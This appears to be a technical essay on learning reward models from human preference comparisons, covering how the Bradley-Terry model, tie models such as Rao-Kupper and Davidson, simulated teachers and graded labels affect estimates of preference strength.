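| True gap | Chance of "left" | Information in one answer | Standard error after 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 | Chance that 100 answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 | almost none |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 | about 240 | almost none |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 | about 1,400 | 16% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 2.0 | about 10,000 | 78% |

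Large gaps are measured least accurately because the estimate depends on a handful of mistakes. At a gap of 4, a labeller makes about two mistakes in 100 answers. Three mistakes would give an estimate of 3.5, two would give 3.9 and one would give 4.6. With no mistakes, the estimate is infinite, and the learner can conclude only that the gap exceeds about 3.5, with 95% confidence. The error as a percentage of the gap is smallest near a gap of 2.4, where it is 15% after 100 answers.

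Answers carry the most information when they are close to a coin toss. When the gap between two clips is unknown, answers that split evenly are good evidence that it is small. A choice between two identical clips teaches the learner nothing, because the gap is already known to be zero.

A single answer carries almost no information about strength. In the experiment with tilted bars, the left bar was better about as often as the right, so people answered "left" about half the time whatever the size of the difference. Xing calculated that one answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Two answers from the same person to the same question carry more information about size, because they agree more often when the difference is larger. Under Bradley-Terry, they agree 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 79% at a gap of 2 and 96% at a gap of 4.

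Large gaps are easier to measure in stages. Suppose two clips differ by 8. If a labeller compares them directly 100 times, there is a 97% chance that all 100 answers will be the same. But if three other clips divide the gap into four steps of 2, the learner can use 25 answers to estimate each step and add the four estimates, for a standard error of roughly 1.2. This assumes the labeller is equally prone to error at every step.

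### Learning from pairs that people see only once

Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, and that nobody can calculate a frequency from one answer. They would be right if the pairs were unrelated, but a reward model gives similar rewards to similar segments, so it can pool answers from different pairs.

In BeamRider, for example, labellers may never see the same two clips twice, but they may see 100 pairs in which the left agent shoots one more ship than the right agent and little else differs. If the network represents all these pairs in much the same way, it must assign them much the same gap. Suppose the labellers prefer the left clip in 88 of them. The total gradient of the loss is then $88(P-1)+12P=100P-88$, which is zero at $P=0.88$, a gap of about 2. The 88 "left" labels widen the gap, and the 12 "right" labels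 narrow it, which keeps it finite.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in an appendix to *ResponseRank* how ordinary reward models learn strength implicitly. The cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities of choice, which determine the gaps between rewards. The model must also give each item one reward, so its gaps have to add up. If it predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. Smooth networks also carry what they learn from one pair over to similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that the loss alone may not recover the true probabilities when each pair appears once with an all-or-nothing label, so the result depends heavily on the network.

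If the teacher never errs and all 100 labels in the BeamRider example are "left", nothing limits the gap, because a model can reach a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. A very flexible network has the same problem even with noisy labels. If it can tell all 100 pairs apart, it can fit each label separately and drive 88 gaps towards infinity in one direction and 12 in the other.

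Regularisation and a limited number of training steps keep the fitted gaps finite, but if the teacher makes no errors, the training settings determine the overall scale of the gaps. Doubling the number of steps could widen every gap without adding information about strength.

The assumed error rate also affects the estimated size of a preference gap. If people press the wrong key 5% of the time regardless of what the clips show, they will choose the better clip at most 95% of the time, and a plain Bradley-Terry model will estimate even an enormous gap at about 2.9. Christiano and colleagues' correction prevents this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. With the correction, a frequency of 94% gives a gap of 4.5 instead of 2.8. The estimate of a strong preference can therefore depend more on the assumed error rate than on the labels, and Christiano and colleagues did not measure theirs.

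Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated labels to test how much strength a reward model picks up in practice. In each of 100 trials, they generated a random reward function and trained a small network on 50 pairs of items, each pair labelled once. They then calculated the correlation between the true and fitted absolute gaps in reward between items. A correlation of 0 would mean that the network had learned nothing about strength, and 1 would mean that it had learned the relative sizes of the gaps perfectly.

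A plain Bradley-Terry fit reached a correlation of 0.53 with the size of the gaps, whether the teacher chose according to the Bradley-Terry model and erred about 8% of the time or never erred. With half as many pairs, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.34, respectively. Ordinary reward models therefore learn something about strength, though a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in the size of the gaps.

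The near-identical results do not support the argument that mistakes reveal strength, because the error-free teacher should have produced a worse result if mistakes had been the main source of information. However, an error rate of 8% gives only about four mistakes in 50 labels, too few to estimate frequencies. The network probably learned the relative sizes from the order of many different items, much as the gem and coin comparisons narrowed the direction of the weights. Its smoothness and regularisation, and the limit of 200 training steps, kept the gaps from growing without bound. The experiment does not show whether mistakes become more useful with thousands of labels.

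### Guarantees for learning from binary preferences

Recent theory gives the optimistic view its best support. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared learning from a noisy number for the total reward of each run of an agent with learning only from binary answers about which of two runs was better, where errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that the number of runs sufficient to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one is of the same order in both cases. It grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples this number.

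The result is less surprising if we think of the binary answer as a very noisy measurement of the reward gap. The learner has to average out noise in either case, and the amount of data this takes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ whether the noise is in a number or a choice. The result also compares binary answers with a rather weak kind of numerical feedback, a single total for the run. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed two-step tasks that a learner can solve efficiently if it sees the reward for each step, but that require a number of runs exponential in the number of features if it sees only totals.

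Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, proved a related result for a broad class of smooth reward functions and environments. In each round, their learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives only one binary label. Its regret, meaning the total reward it loses by not using the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round approaches zero.

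Both guarantees contain constants that depend on how predictable people's choices are. Pavlovic and colleagues multiply their bound by $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/[P(1-P)]$ over all possible reward gaps. If a run has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 in each, the gap can be as large as $H$, and

$$\kappa=e^{H}+2+e^{-H}.$$

This is about 150 for 5 steps, 22,000 for 10 and 72 billion for 25, the number of time steps in a clip in the 2017 experiments. Since $\kappa$ does not depend on the number of rounds, the average loss still approaches zero, but the bound may not be useful for any realistic number of labels.

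Chen, Jia and colleagues avoid an explicit factor of this kind by scaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A separate parameter, $\beta$, determines how reliably people notice a difference in reward, and the bound omits a constant that depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, people would prefer the best possible run to the worst only 73% of the time. With $\beta=10$, they would almost never choose the worst, and the largest value of $1/[P(1-P)]$ would again be about 22,000. For a fixed $\beta$, binary answers are as good as numerical ones up to a constant, but that constant may be large when people have strong and consistent preferences.

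The same cause makes large gaps hard to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain that the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. An error of one percentage point in the probability becomes an error of 0.04 in a gap near 0, but about 1.5 in a gap near 5.

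Their remedy is to compare responses with a progressively better opponent. Suppose that two responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Against a poor response with a reward of 0, the better one wins 99.995% of the time and the other 99.966%, so the learner would need a huge number of answers to tell them apart. Compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. Their algorithm therefore trains a model against a fixed opponent, makes the improved model the next opponent, and repeats this about as many times as the range of the rewards, $R_{\max}$. The number of samples in their guarantee grows as $R_{\max}^7$ instead of exponentially, which is a theoretical advance, although the factor is still ten million at a range of 10.

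Chen, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing response pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model to label them. One drew both responses from the latest model, and the other drew one of them from the original model. After two rounds, the resulting models beat the original in 86.95% and 86.83% of cases, respectively, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. The first method, which gave closer comparisons, produced a clearly better model, although the win rates against the weak original model barely showed the difference.

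### When error rates do not measure strength

These proofs assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's errors correctly. Whitfill and Slocum question this assumption with two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People might choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, and Bradley-Terry would then assign both improvements the same large gap. Collecting more answers would not correct this, because the frequencies are the same.

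The example works because a choice frequency depends on two things, how much better one option is and how easily people can see that it is better. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, there is nothing to weigh against the mistake and little room for error. A serious difference can likewise produce frequencies near 50% if people fail to notice it. Xing describes this with the formula

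$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\eta+\beta d,$$

where $d$ is the gap that the person would recognise after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer response. Even if $\eta$ is zero, the frequencies reveal only the product $\beta d$. A gap of 0.2 that people examine closely and a gap of 2 that they barely notice can produce the same answers. The same limitation applies to the HelpSteer3 result, because annotators may agree more on "strong" preferences either because the difference is larger or because it is easier to judge.

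If $\beta$ were the same for every person and every pair, it would harmlessly rescale the rewards. In the experiment with tilted bars, it varied sixfold between people. For a one-step difference, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Fitting Bradley-Terry to each person's choices would give a gap of 0.45 for the first and 2.7 for the second, although the physical difference is the same. In Xing's model, $\beta$ includes eyesight and effort as well as attention, and people may vary less when they judge robots or text. But researchers who pool answers from many labellers cannot correct for the variation unless the dataset records who gave each answer.

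Uneven attention can reverse the order of two rewards. In an example from Xing, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because A's advantage over C is hard to see and B's is obvious. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward of about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C 0. B's wide margin over C raises its fitted reward more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

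Under Bradley-Terry, the score gaps around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero, so real data can show whether such distortions are common. Xing checked this with 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. In these votes, 4.2% of the pattern could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically clear (p = 0.008) but small, and the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. This is reassuring about the order of the models but less so about strength, because scores that treat a spelling mistake like a medical error can still be consistent with one another.

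Whitfill and Slocum also offer empirical evidence against inferring strength from choices. They asked labellers how much money each improvement was worth. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices. Some of this difference is expected, because only the first model learned from amounts of money, but a reward model that had recovered strength well from choices should have come closer. They also found that the amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This doesn't count against Bradley-Terry, which assumes logistic noise in the judgement of each pair, not a logistic distribution of gaps across pairs.

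Most datasets also pool answers from different people, and disagreement between people does not necessarily mean that anyone's preference is weak. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous questions, different interpretations and different values as other causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators answer without having a preference. If these annotators follow a habit, such as choosing the longer response, the answer frequencies will look like a preference that nobody holds.

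Suppose that 60% of labellers choose the left clip. Everyone may prefer it very slightly, with a gap of 0.4, or 60% may strongly prefer the left clip and 40% the right. Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 0.4 in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their earlier answer only 52% of the time in the first and almost always in the second.

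## What the "equal" answer adds, in models and in simulation

Measuring a large reward gap from labellers' mistakes takes many answers, because labellers seldom make mistakes when the gap is large. The "equal" option provides another source of information about preference strength, because it means that the gap is small, whereas "left" and "right" put no upper limit on it.

Suppose an error-free labeller answers "equal" whenever the size of the gap, $|d|$, is at most an indifference threshold $\delta$. "Left" then means that $d$ is above $\delta$, and "right" that it is below $-\delta$. In the gem and coin example, a "left" or "right" answer narrows the possible weights to a half-space, while "equal" narrows them to a strip between two parallel lines.

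If a labeller answers "equal" whenever the gap in value is below a threshold, the labels can distinguish some reward functions that strict preferences cannot. With a threshold of 2, the labeller calls the top and middle outcomes equal if the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, but calls the middle and bottom ones equal if they are worth 10, 1 and 0. The learner can then work out whether the agent should take an even gamble between the top and bottom outcomes over the middle one for certain. But the values 10, 7 and 0 produce the same three strict answers as 10, 3 and 0, although the agent should refuse the gamble in the first case and accept it in the second. The "equal" option helps only when some of the gaps are smaller than the threshold.

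The "equal" answer is also not transitive. With the same threshold, a labeller who compares clips worth 0, 1.5 and 3 calls the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefers the third to the first. A reward model that treats every "equal" as a gap of exactly zero cannot fit all three answers.

### Giving ties their own probability

Researchers can replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability, instead of training on a target of 0.5, as in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), or discarding tied pairs. Statisticians had worked out such models by 1970.

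P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first of two well-known tie models in 1967. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences and will declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

The derivation starts from another way of reading Bradley-Terry. Suppose that the labeller perceives the true gap plus some random noise, $d+\varepsilon$, and picks the left clip if the result is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of "left" is $F(d)$, where $F(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Rao and Kupper replaced the single cut-off at zero with two, at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. The labeller answers "left" if the perceived gap is above $\alpha$, "right" if it is below $-\alpha$, and "equal"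 otherwise:

$$P(\text{left})=F(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{right})=F(-d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{equal})=1-P(\text{left})-P(\text{right}).$$

With a threshold $\alpha$ of 1, a true gap of 0 gives 27% "left", 46% "equal" and 27% "right". A gap of 2 gives 73%, 22% and 5%. Setting $\alpha$ to zero reduces the model to Bradley-Terry, and adding more thresholds extends it to scales with more than three levels.

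Roger Davidson's alternative of 1970 starts from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed for choices in general. Applied here, the rule requires the odds of "left" against "right" to depend only on the two rewards, and so to stay at $e^d$ whether or not the labeller has an "equal" option. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. At a gap of 2 and a threshold of 1, its odds are about 15 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. Davidson kept the odds at $e^d$ and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, so that

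$$P(\text{left}):P(\text{equal}):P(\text{right})=e^{d/2}:c:e^{-d/2},$$

where $c$ sets how common ties are. If $c=1.72$, equally good clips again tie 46% of the time. At larger gaps, though, ties die out more slowly than under Rao-Kupper. At a gap of 4, Davidson's model predicts 19% ties and Rao and Kupper's 4%. Rao and Kupper's model has the more natural account of why people call ties, but only data on how often they do so at large gaps could decide between the two.

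Under the Rao-Kupper model, adding an "equal" option greatly reduces the number of answers needed to measure a large gap. At a gap of 4, a labeller who must pick a side picks the worse clip about once in 56 answers, and the estimate depends on counting those mistakes. With a threshold of 1, the same labeller says "equal" about once in 25 answers, which gives the learner more events to count. Based on the Fisher information, a standard error of 0.2 requires about 550 three-way answers, compared with about 1,400 two-way answers. At a gap of 2, it requires about 125 three-way answers or 240 two-way answers. For two equally good clips, the option only reduces the number from 100 to 87. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ is known and that people use the option as the model describes.

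### How the simpler treatments distort the gap

Suppose that labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1, and that each pair comes up so often that the frequencies are exact. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives these gaps:

| True gap | Left / equal / right | Fitted gap with a target of 0.5 | Fitted gap with ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 46% / 27% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% / 38% / 12% | 0.80 | 1.43 |
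| 2 | 73% / 22% / 5% | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 95% / 4% / 1% | 3.58 | 4.96 |

A target of 0.5 counts half of the ties for each side. At a gap of 2, this gives "left" a share of 84%, which Bradley-Terry converts into a gap of 1.67. Discarding the ties leaves about 15 "left" answers for every "right", or 94%, which converts into a gap of 2.74.

The 0.5 target shrinks a gap of 1 by 20% and a gap of 4 by only 10%, so large gaps look relatively larger than they are. Discarding ties stretches the same gaps by 43% and 24%, so large gaps look relatively smaller. Both treatments preserve the order of the gaps, and the error would do no harm if it rescaled them all equally.

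A Rao-Kupper fit recovers the true gap, even though a single tie pulls the gap towards zero in that model too. At a gap of 2, a tie pulls with a gradient of 0.68, compared with 0.38 when ties are given a target of 0.5. A "left" label also widens the gap more strongly, with a gradient of 0.27 instead of 0.12, because the model gives "left" a probability of only 73%. When 73% of answers are "left", 22% "equal" and 5% "right", the gradients cancel at a gap of exactly 2.

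Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the general formula for the shrinkage. They considered labellers who see no real difference but have to choose a side, and so pick one at random. On average, this produces the same loss as a target of 0.5. With $\theta=e^\alpha$, the fitted gap is

$$\hat d=d+\ln\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

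The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, and its size never exceeds $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. This limit is 0.43 for a threshold of 1 and 0.96 for $\theta=5$, the value Liu, Ge and Zhu used in their larger experiments. A term this small matters little for a gap of 10, but they point out that most gaps are small. Earlier researchers estimated that 83.6% of the gaps in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, lay between −0.6 and 2.94.

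If Davidson's model is right, the odds of "left" against "right" among the strict answers are exactly $e^d$, so discarding the ties wastes data but introduces no bias. Giving ties a target of 0.5 would shrink a gap of 2 to 1.07. The best shortcut therefore depends on how people decide to call a tie, and researchers rarely have evidence about that when they choose a shortcut.

### Experiments with tie models

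Most tests of tie models use language models. Chen, Yang and colleagues built both tie models into direct preference optimisation and tried them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They treated the best and worst versions as a clear preference and the two versions with the closest scores as a tie. They set both tie models so that equally good outputs would tie half the time.

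Adding the tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary training but not with either tie model. The tie models performed about as well as ordinary training on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the original language model, which is a modest gain over discarding ties. The experiment did not test the 0.5 target, because ordinary training treated each tied pair as a strict preference for the output with the slightly higher score.

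Chen, Yang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in the fitted gaps on new translation pairs. After training on clear pairs alone, which give a model little information about small differences, the gaps for tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model strongly favoured one side or the other in pairs that were almost equally good. After training with the Rao-Kupper model, the standard deviation was 1.3. Accuracy at recognising ties rose from 33% to 72%, while accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

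Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, mark ties in HH-RLHF, then compared training with a tie model against training on the original strict labels. The tie model won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and it won clearly when the data contained only tied pairs. But of the same 160,000-plus pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553. The threshold evidently varies widely between labellers, so a single $\alpha$ for a whole dataset is a rough approximation. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

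### Simulated teachers that call ties

The best-known evidence on agents that learn to move comes from B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark of simulated teachers. Lee and colleagues started with a teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, then changed one feature at a time. The Equal teacher labels near-ties as equal, and the Skip teacher skips pairs in which both clips earn too little. Other teachers choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, give the wrong answer 10% of the time, or put more weight on the end of a clip.

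Both rules set the threshold at a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If an agent earns 400 over a 1,000-step episode, it earns 20 on average in a 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2. Earlier in training, when the agent earned only 20 per episode, the threshold was 0.1. An early "equal" therefore means a much smaller gap than a later one, though the dataset records both as 0.5.

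On Quadruped, a harder task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, agents did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the teacher that always picked the better clip. That teacher's labels are all correct, but a "left" label on two nearly identical clips still pushes their rewards apart without limit, and the network may tie the difference to an irrelevant feature.

The information an "equal" label gives about the size of the reward gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the Skip teacher did well and gave no labels for the pairs it skipped. Rewards in Quadruped are never negative, so when the Skip teacher skips a pair because both clips earn less than 2, the gap between them is also less than 2, and the Equal teacher would have called them equal. Both teachers thus avoid strict labels on these pairs. The result is good evidence against forcing a choice on near-ties, but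 it does not show that training on them with a target of 0.5 is better than discarding them.

Agents learned fairly efficiently from the Equal, Skip and always-decisive teachers, but often did poorly with teachers that made mistakes. This is another reason to offer the "equal" option, if people use it when they would otherwise have guessed. At a gap of 1, a Bradley-Terry labeller picks the worse clip 27% of the time, compared with 12% in the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1.

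Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs for the Equal teacher on Quadruped. Choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain produced more ties than other methods but still led to higher returns. A high share of ties therefore doesn't by itself mean that the pairs were badly chosen.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, added a separate loss for ties to four existing methods, which they describe as largely ignoring ties, and tested it on ten simulated tasks using the Equal teacher from B-Pref. The loss penalises the squared difference between the two predicted rewards. They averaged it separately from the loss on strict answers and usually gave it a weight of 0.05, so even a large number of ties cannot outweigh the strict answers.

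The largest gain came in a task where the agent guides a ball to a target and fewer than 5% of the answers were strict. There, the average return of PEBBLE, one of the four methods, rose from 1.25 to 677, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 897. In a hopping task that also had few strict answers, PEBBLE's return rose from 0.17 to 20, far below the 254 of an agent trained on the true reward. The average improvement over the other eight tasks was 27%. The results varied widely between the five runs of each experiment, but they suggest that ties are most useful when few answers are strict.

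*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) directly compares using the 0.5 target with discarding equal pairs, and the choice hardly mattered. The method uses preferences to train a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, rather than a reward model. A simulated teacher compares two predictions of a single step and prefers the one closer to the truth. By default, the method discards pairs whose predictions are equally far off.

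Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried both treatments with 10,000 labels in three puzzle environments, using two ways of choosing questions in each. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 when they chose questions at random, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 when they chose uncertain ones. In the other two environments the differences were smaller, and most were within the margin of error. The ties were exact, so the test did not measure the bias that arises when people call small but real differences equal.

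### When "equal" tells the learner little or misleads it

In a game with sparse rewards, most short clips contain no points, so most pairs tie. Christiano and colleagues noticed this with their simulated teacher in the Atari games. They wrote that ties still give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common", and that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips instead of single frames.

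A simple calculation supports their explanation. Suppose that each time step has an independent 1% chance of earning a point. Two single steps then tie 98% of the time, and the average answer carries 0.16 bits. Two clips of 25 steps tie about 64% of the time. A target of 0.5 is accurate for these ties, but they mostly teach the model that one uneventful clip is worth as much as another. The model has to learn from the few strict answers what earns points. B-Pref uses only tasks with frequent rewards, so it provides no evidence on this case.

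Two clips can also tie because both are bad. In the Bradley-Terry model, a tie between two failures has the same effect as a tie between two perfect performances. If ties between failures are discarded, the learned reward function may score one failure above another. Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example from the ball task in which two agents both missed the target and earned a true reward of zero, but the learned reward function gave them different values. An agent trained on such a function may pursue the higher-scoring kind of failure, and an "equal" label would help correct this.

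Some researchers try to avoid such pairs. Ni and colleagues select pairs in which the robot moves a lot and in different directions, because clips with little or similar movement are hard to label. Their agents learned faster than those trained with competing methods, but the researchers also changed how the agents explore, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

Labellers may also press "equal" to save effort. Under the 2017 instructions, contractors were to keep "can't tell" to a minimum but had no such limit on ties. Suppose a labeller answers "equal" on a random 20% of pairs without looking and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry. If ties are given a target of 0.5, "left" can never get more than 90% of the weight, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2, and a true gap of 4 comes out as about 2.0. The Rao-Kupper model also fits these answers poorly, because it makes ties rare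 at large gaps. Discarding the ties gives the correct gap of 4, although this treatment distorts honest ties most in the table above.

The most avoidable problem is confusing "equal" with "incomparable". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats them as separate answers, alongside the two strict preferences, and notes that a labeller may be unable to compare two options because the data are incomplete or the question is ambiguous. Conflicting goals can also prevent a comparison, for example when one robot is faster and the other steadier. One way to tell the two answers apart is to improve one clip by clearly more than the labeller's threshold. A labeller who found the clips equal will now prefer the improved one, but a labeller who found them incomparable may still be unable to choose.

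The stored label often hides this difference. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for coping with wrong labels, uses $(0.5,0.5)$ for "equally preferable", the same code that Ni and colleagues use for "incomparable". The wording probably did not affect Ni and colleagues' simulated results, because their teacher could always compare two clips by their true rewards. With people, it could do real damage. Suppose the reward model correctly puts the left clip ahead by 4, but a labeller who could not see what was happening gives an answer that the system stores as 0.5. That label pulls the gap towards zero with a gradient of 0.48, while a correct "left" label widens it with a gradient of only 0.018. It would take about 27 correct labels to offset the one that should have been discarded.

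## Simulated comparisons of three-way labels with scores and graded labels

A simulated teacher's labels come from the true reward, so they can include the strength of a preference as easily as its direction. Since 2017, researchers have used such teachers to test agents trained on comparisons against agents trained on scores or graded labels. In the earliest of these experiments, the richer labels did worse, even though simulated teachers give exact or nearly exact numbers, which should favour richer labels.

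### True scores against comparisons in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested scores as one of several changes to their method. The simulated teacher reported the true total reward of a segment, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising squared error. They used 700 labels and averaged five runs on the simulated robot tasks, and used about 5,500 labels and usually three runs on the Atari games. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks. On Atari, the two kinds of label often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

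Anyone who has the totals of two segments can work out which is higher, so scores contain at least as much information as comparisons. Scores must therefore have done worse because of how the reward model learned from the totals. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the totals hard to predict.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per segment while it is still falling over and 100 once it can run. If the model predicts 2 for the first segment and 90 for the second, the squared errors are 1 and 100. Training then mainly corrects the 10% error in the good segment and hardly changes the prediction for the poor one, which is twice the true value. A network that cannot fit everything will fail to capture the small differences between poor segments, which the robot has to learn from early in training. The cross-entropy loss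 for comparisons avoids this problem because its derivative with respect to the reward gap is never larger than 1, so no single pair can dominate the fit.

Predicting totals also requires the network to learn the general level of the rewards. The agent does not need this level, since Christiano and colleagues shifted the reward model's output to a mean of zero.

The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers clipped the Atari rewards, so the model in effect had to predict only their sign, and comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. This support is only indirect, since the games differ from the robot tasks in many other ways. Clipping would not have suited the robot tasks, because the relative sizes of their rewards matter for learning.

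The experiment is good evidence against fitting raw scores by squared error. It provides little evidence about graded labels, which describe the difference between two segments and usually have a fixed range.

### Cao, Wong and Lin's scaled preferences

In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested their proposal that people should enter a number between 0 and 1. They used five simulated robots and an algorithm that computes the number from the true rewards. The algorithm sorts the rewards of all the segments in its memory and takes the 10th and 90th percentiles as $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. It then rescales the reward of the better segment in the pair:

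$$s=\frac{R_{\text{better}}-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\quad\text{cut off at 0 and 1.}$$

The label is $0.5+0.5s$ if the left segment is better, $0.5-0.5s$ if the right one is, and 0.5 if they are equal. The reward model trains on this soft label with the same cross-entropy loss as in 2017.

With 1,400 labels, the agent trained on scaled labels earned about 1,000 more reward on Walker than the one trained on three-way labels. It earned about 350 on Swimmer, compared with 300, and about 4,000 on Cheetah, compared with 3,000 to 3,500. On Ant it reached positive rewards sooner. On Hopper all the methods earned similar rewards. With 700 labels, rewards were generally lower, but agents trained on scaled labels still earned more than those trained on three-way labels, except on Hopper. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling is "always much better", but their Hopper result contradicts this.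 They report no statistical tests.

A larger problem is that the algorithm doesn't measure strength of preference. It uses the worse segment's reward only to decide which segment is better. The table shows the algorithm's labels when $R_{\min}$ is 0 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, and the reward gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss for each label.

| Left reward | Right reward | True gap | Label | Gap the label asks for |
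|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 3.66 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.975 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Two excellent segments that are almost equally good get a label of 0.975, a near-absolute preference. A mediocre segment that clearly beats a worthless one gets 0.65. If both segments fall below the 10th percentile, the label is 0.5 however much they differ, and if the better one is above the 90th, the label is 0 or 1.

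These labels also contradict one another. For example, if three segments are worth 9.5, 9.4 and 3, the labels imply a gap of 3.66 between the first and second, 3.48 between the second and third, and 3.66 between the first and third, but the first two gaps add up to 7.14. If each pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives gaps of about 3.0 and 2.9, while the true gaps are 0.1 and 6.4. Plain "left" and "right" labels with ordinary regularisation would also space the three segments evenly, so in this example the scaled labels give no extra information about the relative sizes of the gaps.

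Three features of the labels could explain why the agents did better. The labels contain extra information about how good the better segment is compared with everything the agent has done. They also give the most weight in training to pairs that contain a very good segment and hardly any to pairs in which both are poor. This resembles the Skip teacher in B-Pref, which leaves out pairs of poor segments and helped the Quadruped agents. Finally, soft labels keep most of the fitted gaps finite, as some forms of regularisation do. Cao and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these effects. A label computed from the gap itself would have been a useful control.

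The results of the agents trained on the true reward raise another doubt. On Swimmer they earned only about 150, half as much as agents trained on three-way labels, and on Walker they earned about 500 less. Ni and colleagues treat training on the true reward as the upper limit for this kind of experiment, since the teacher's answers come from that reward. Agents can slightly exceed this limit, as Christiano and colleagues' agents did with 1,400 simulated labels, perhaps because the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. But a twofold difference suggests that the training settings suited some methods better than others.

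Cao and colleagues describe their scale inconsistently, but this is probably only a mistake in the text, because agents trained with the ends mixed up would have learned to prefer worse behaviour. The paper also describes the labels as human inputs, but the algorithm computes them from known rewards, so nobody had to judge whether a preference was worth 0.87 or 0.78.

They did try less accurate labels in one experiment, where a regression model learned from the first labels and predicted the rest. When the model predicted 30% of the 1,400 labels, the agents did about as well as before on every task except Cheetah, where prediction errors were also largest (typically about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1). When it predicted half, performance fell to about the level of the agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on only 700 computed labels had done better than that on most tasks, so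 adding 700 predicted labels seems to have hurt performance. This is a reason for caution about graded labels from people if their numbers are unreliable.

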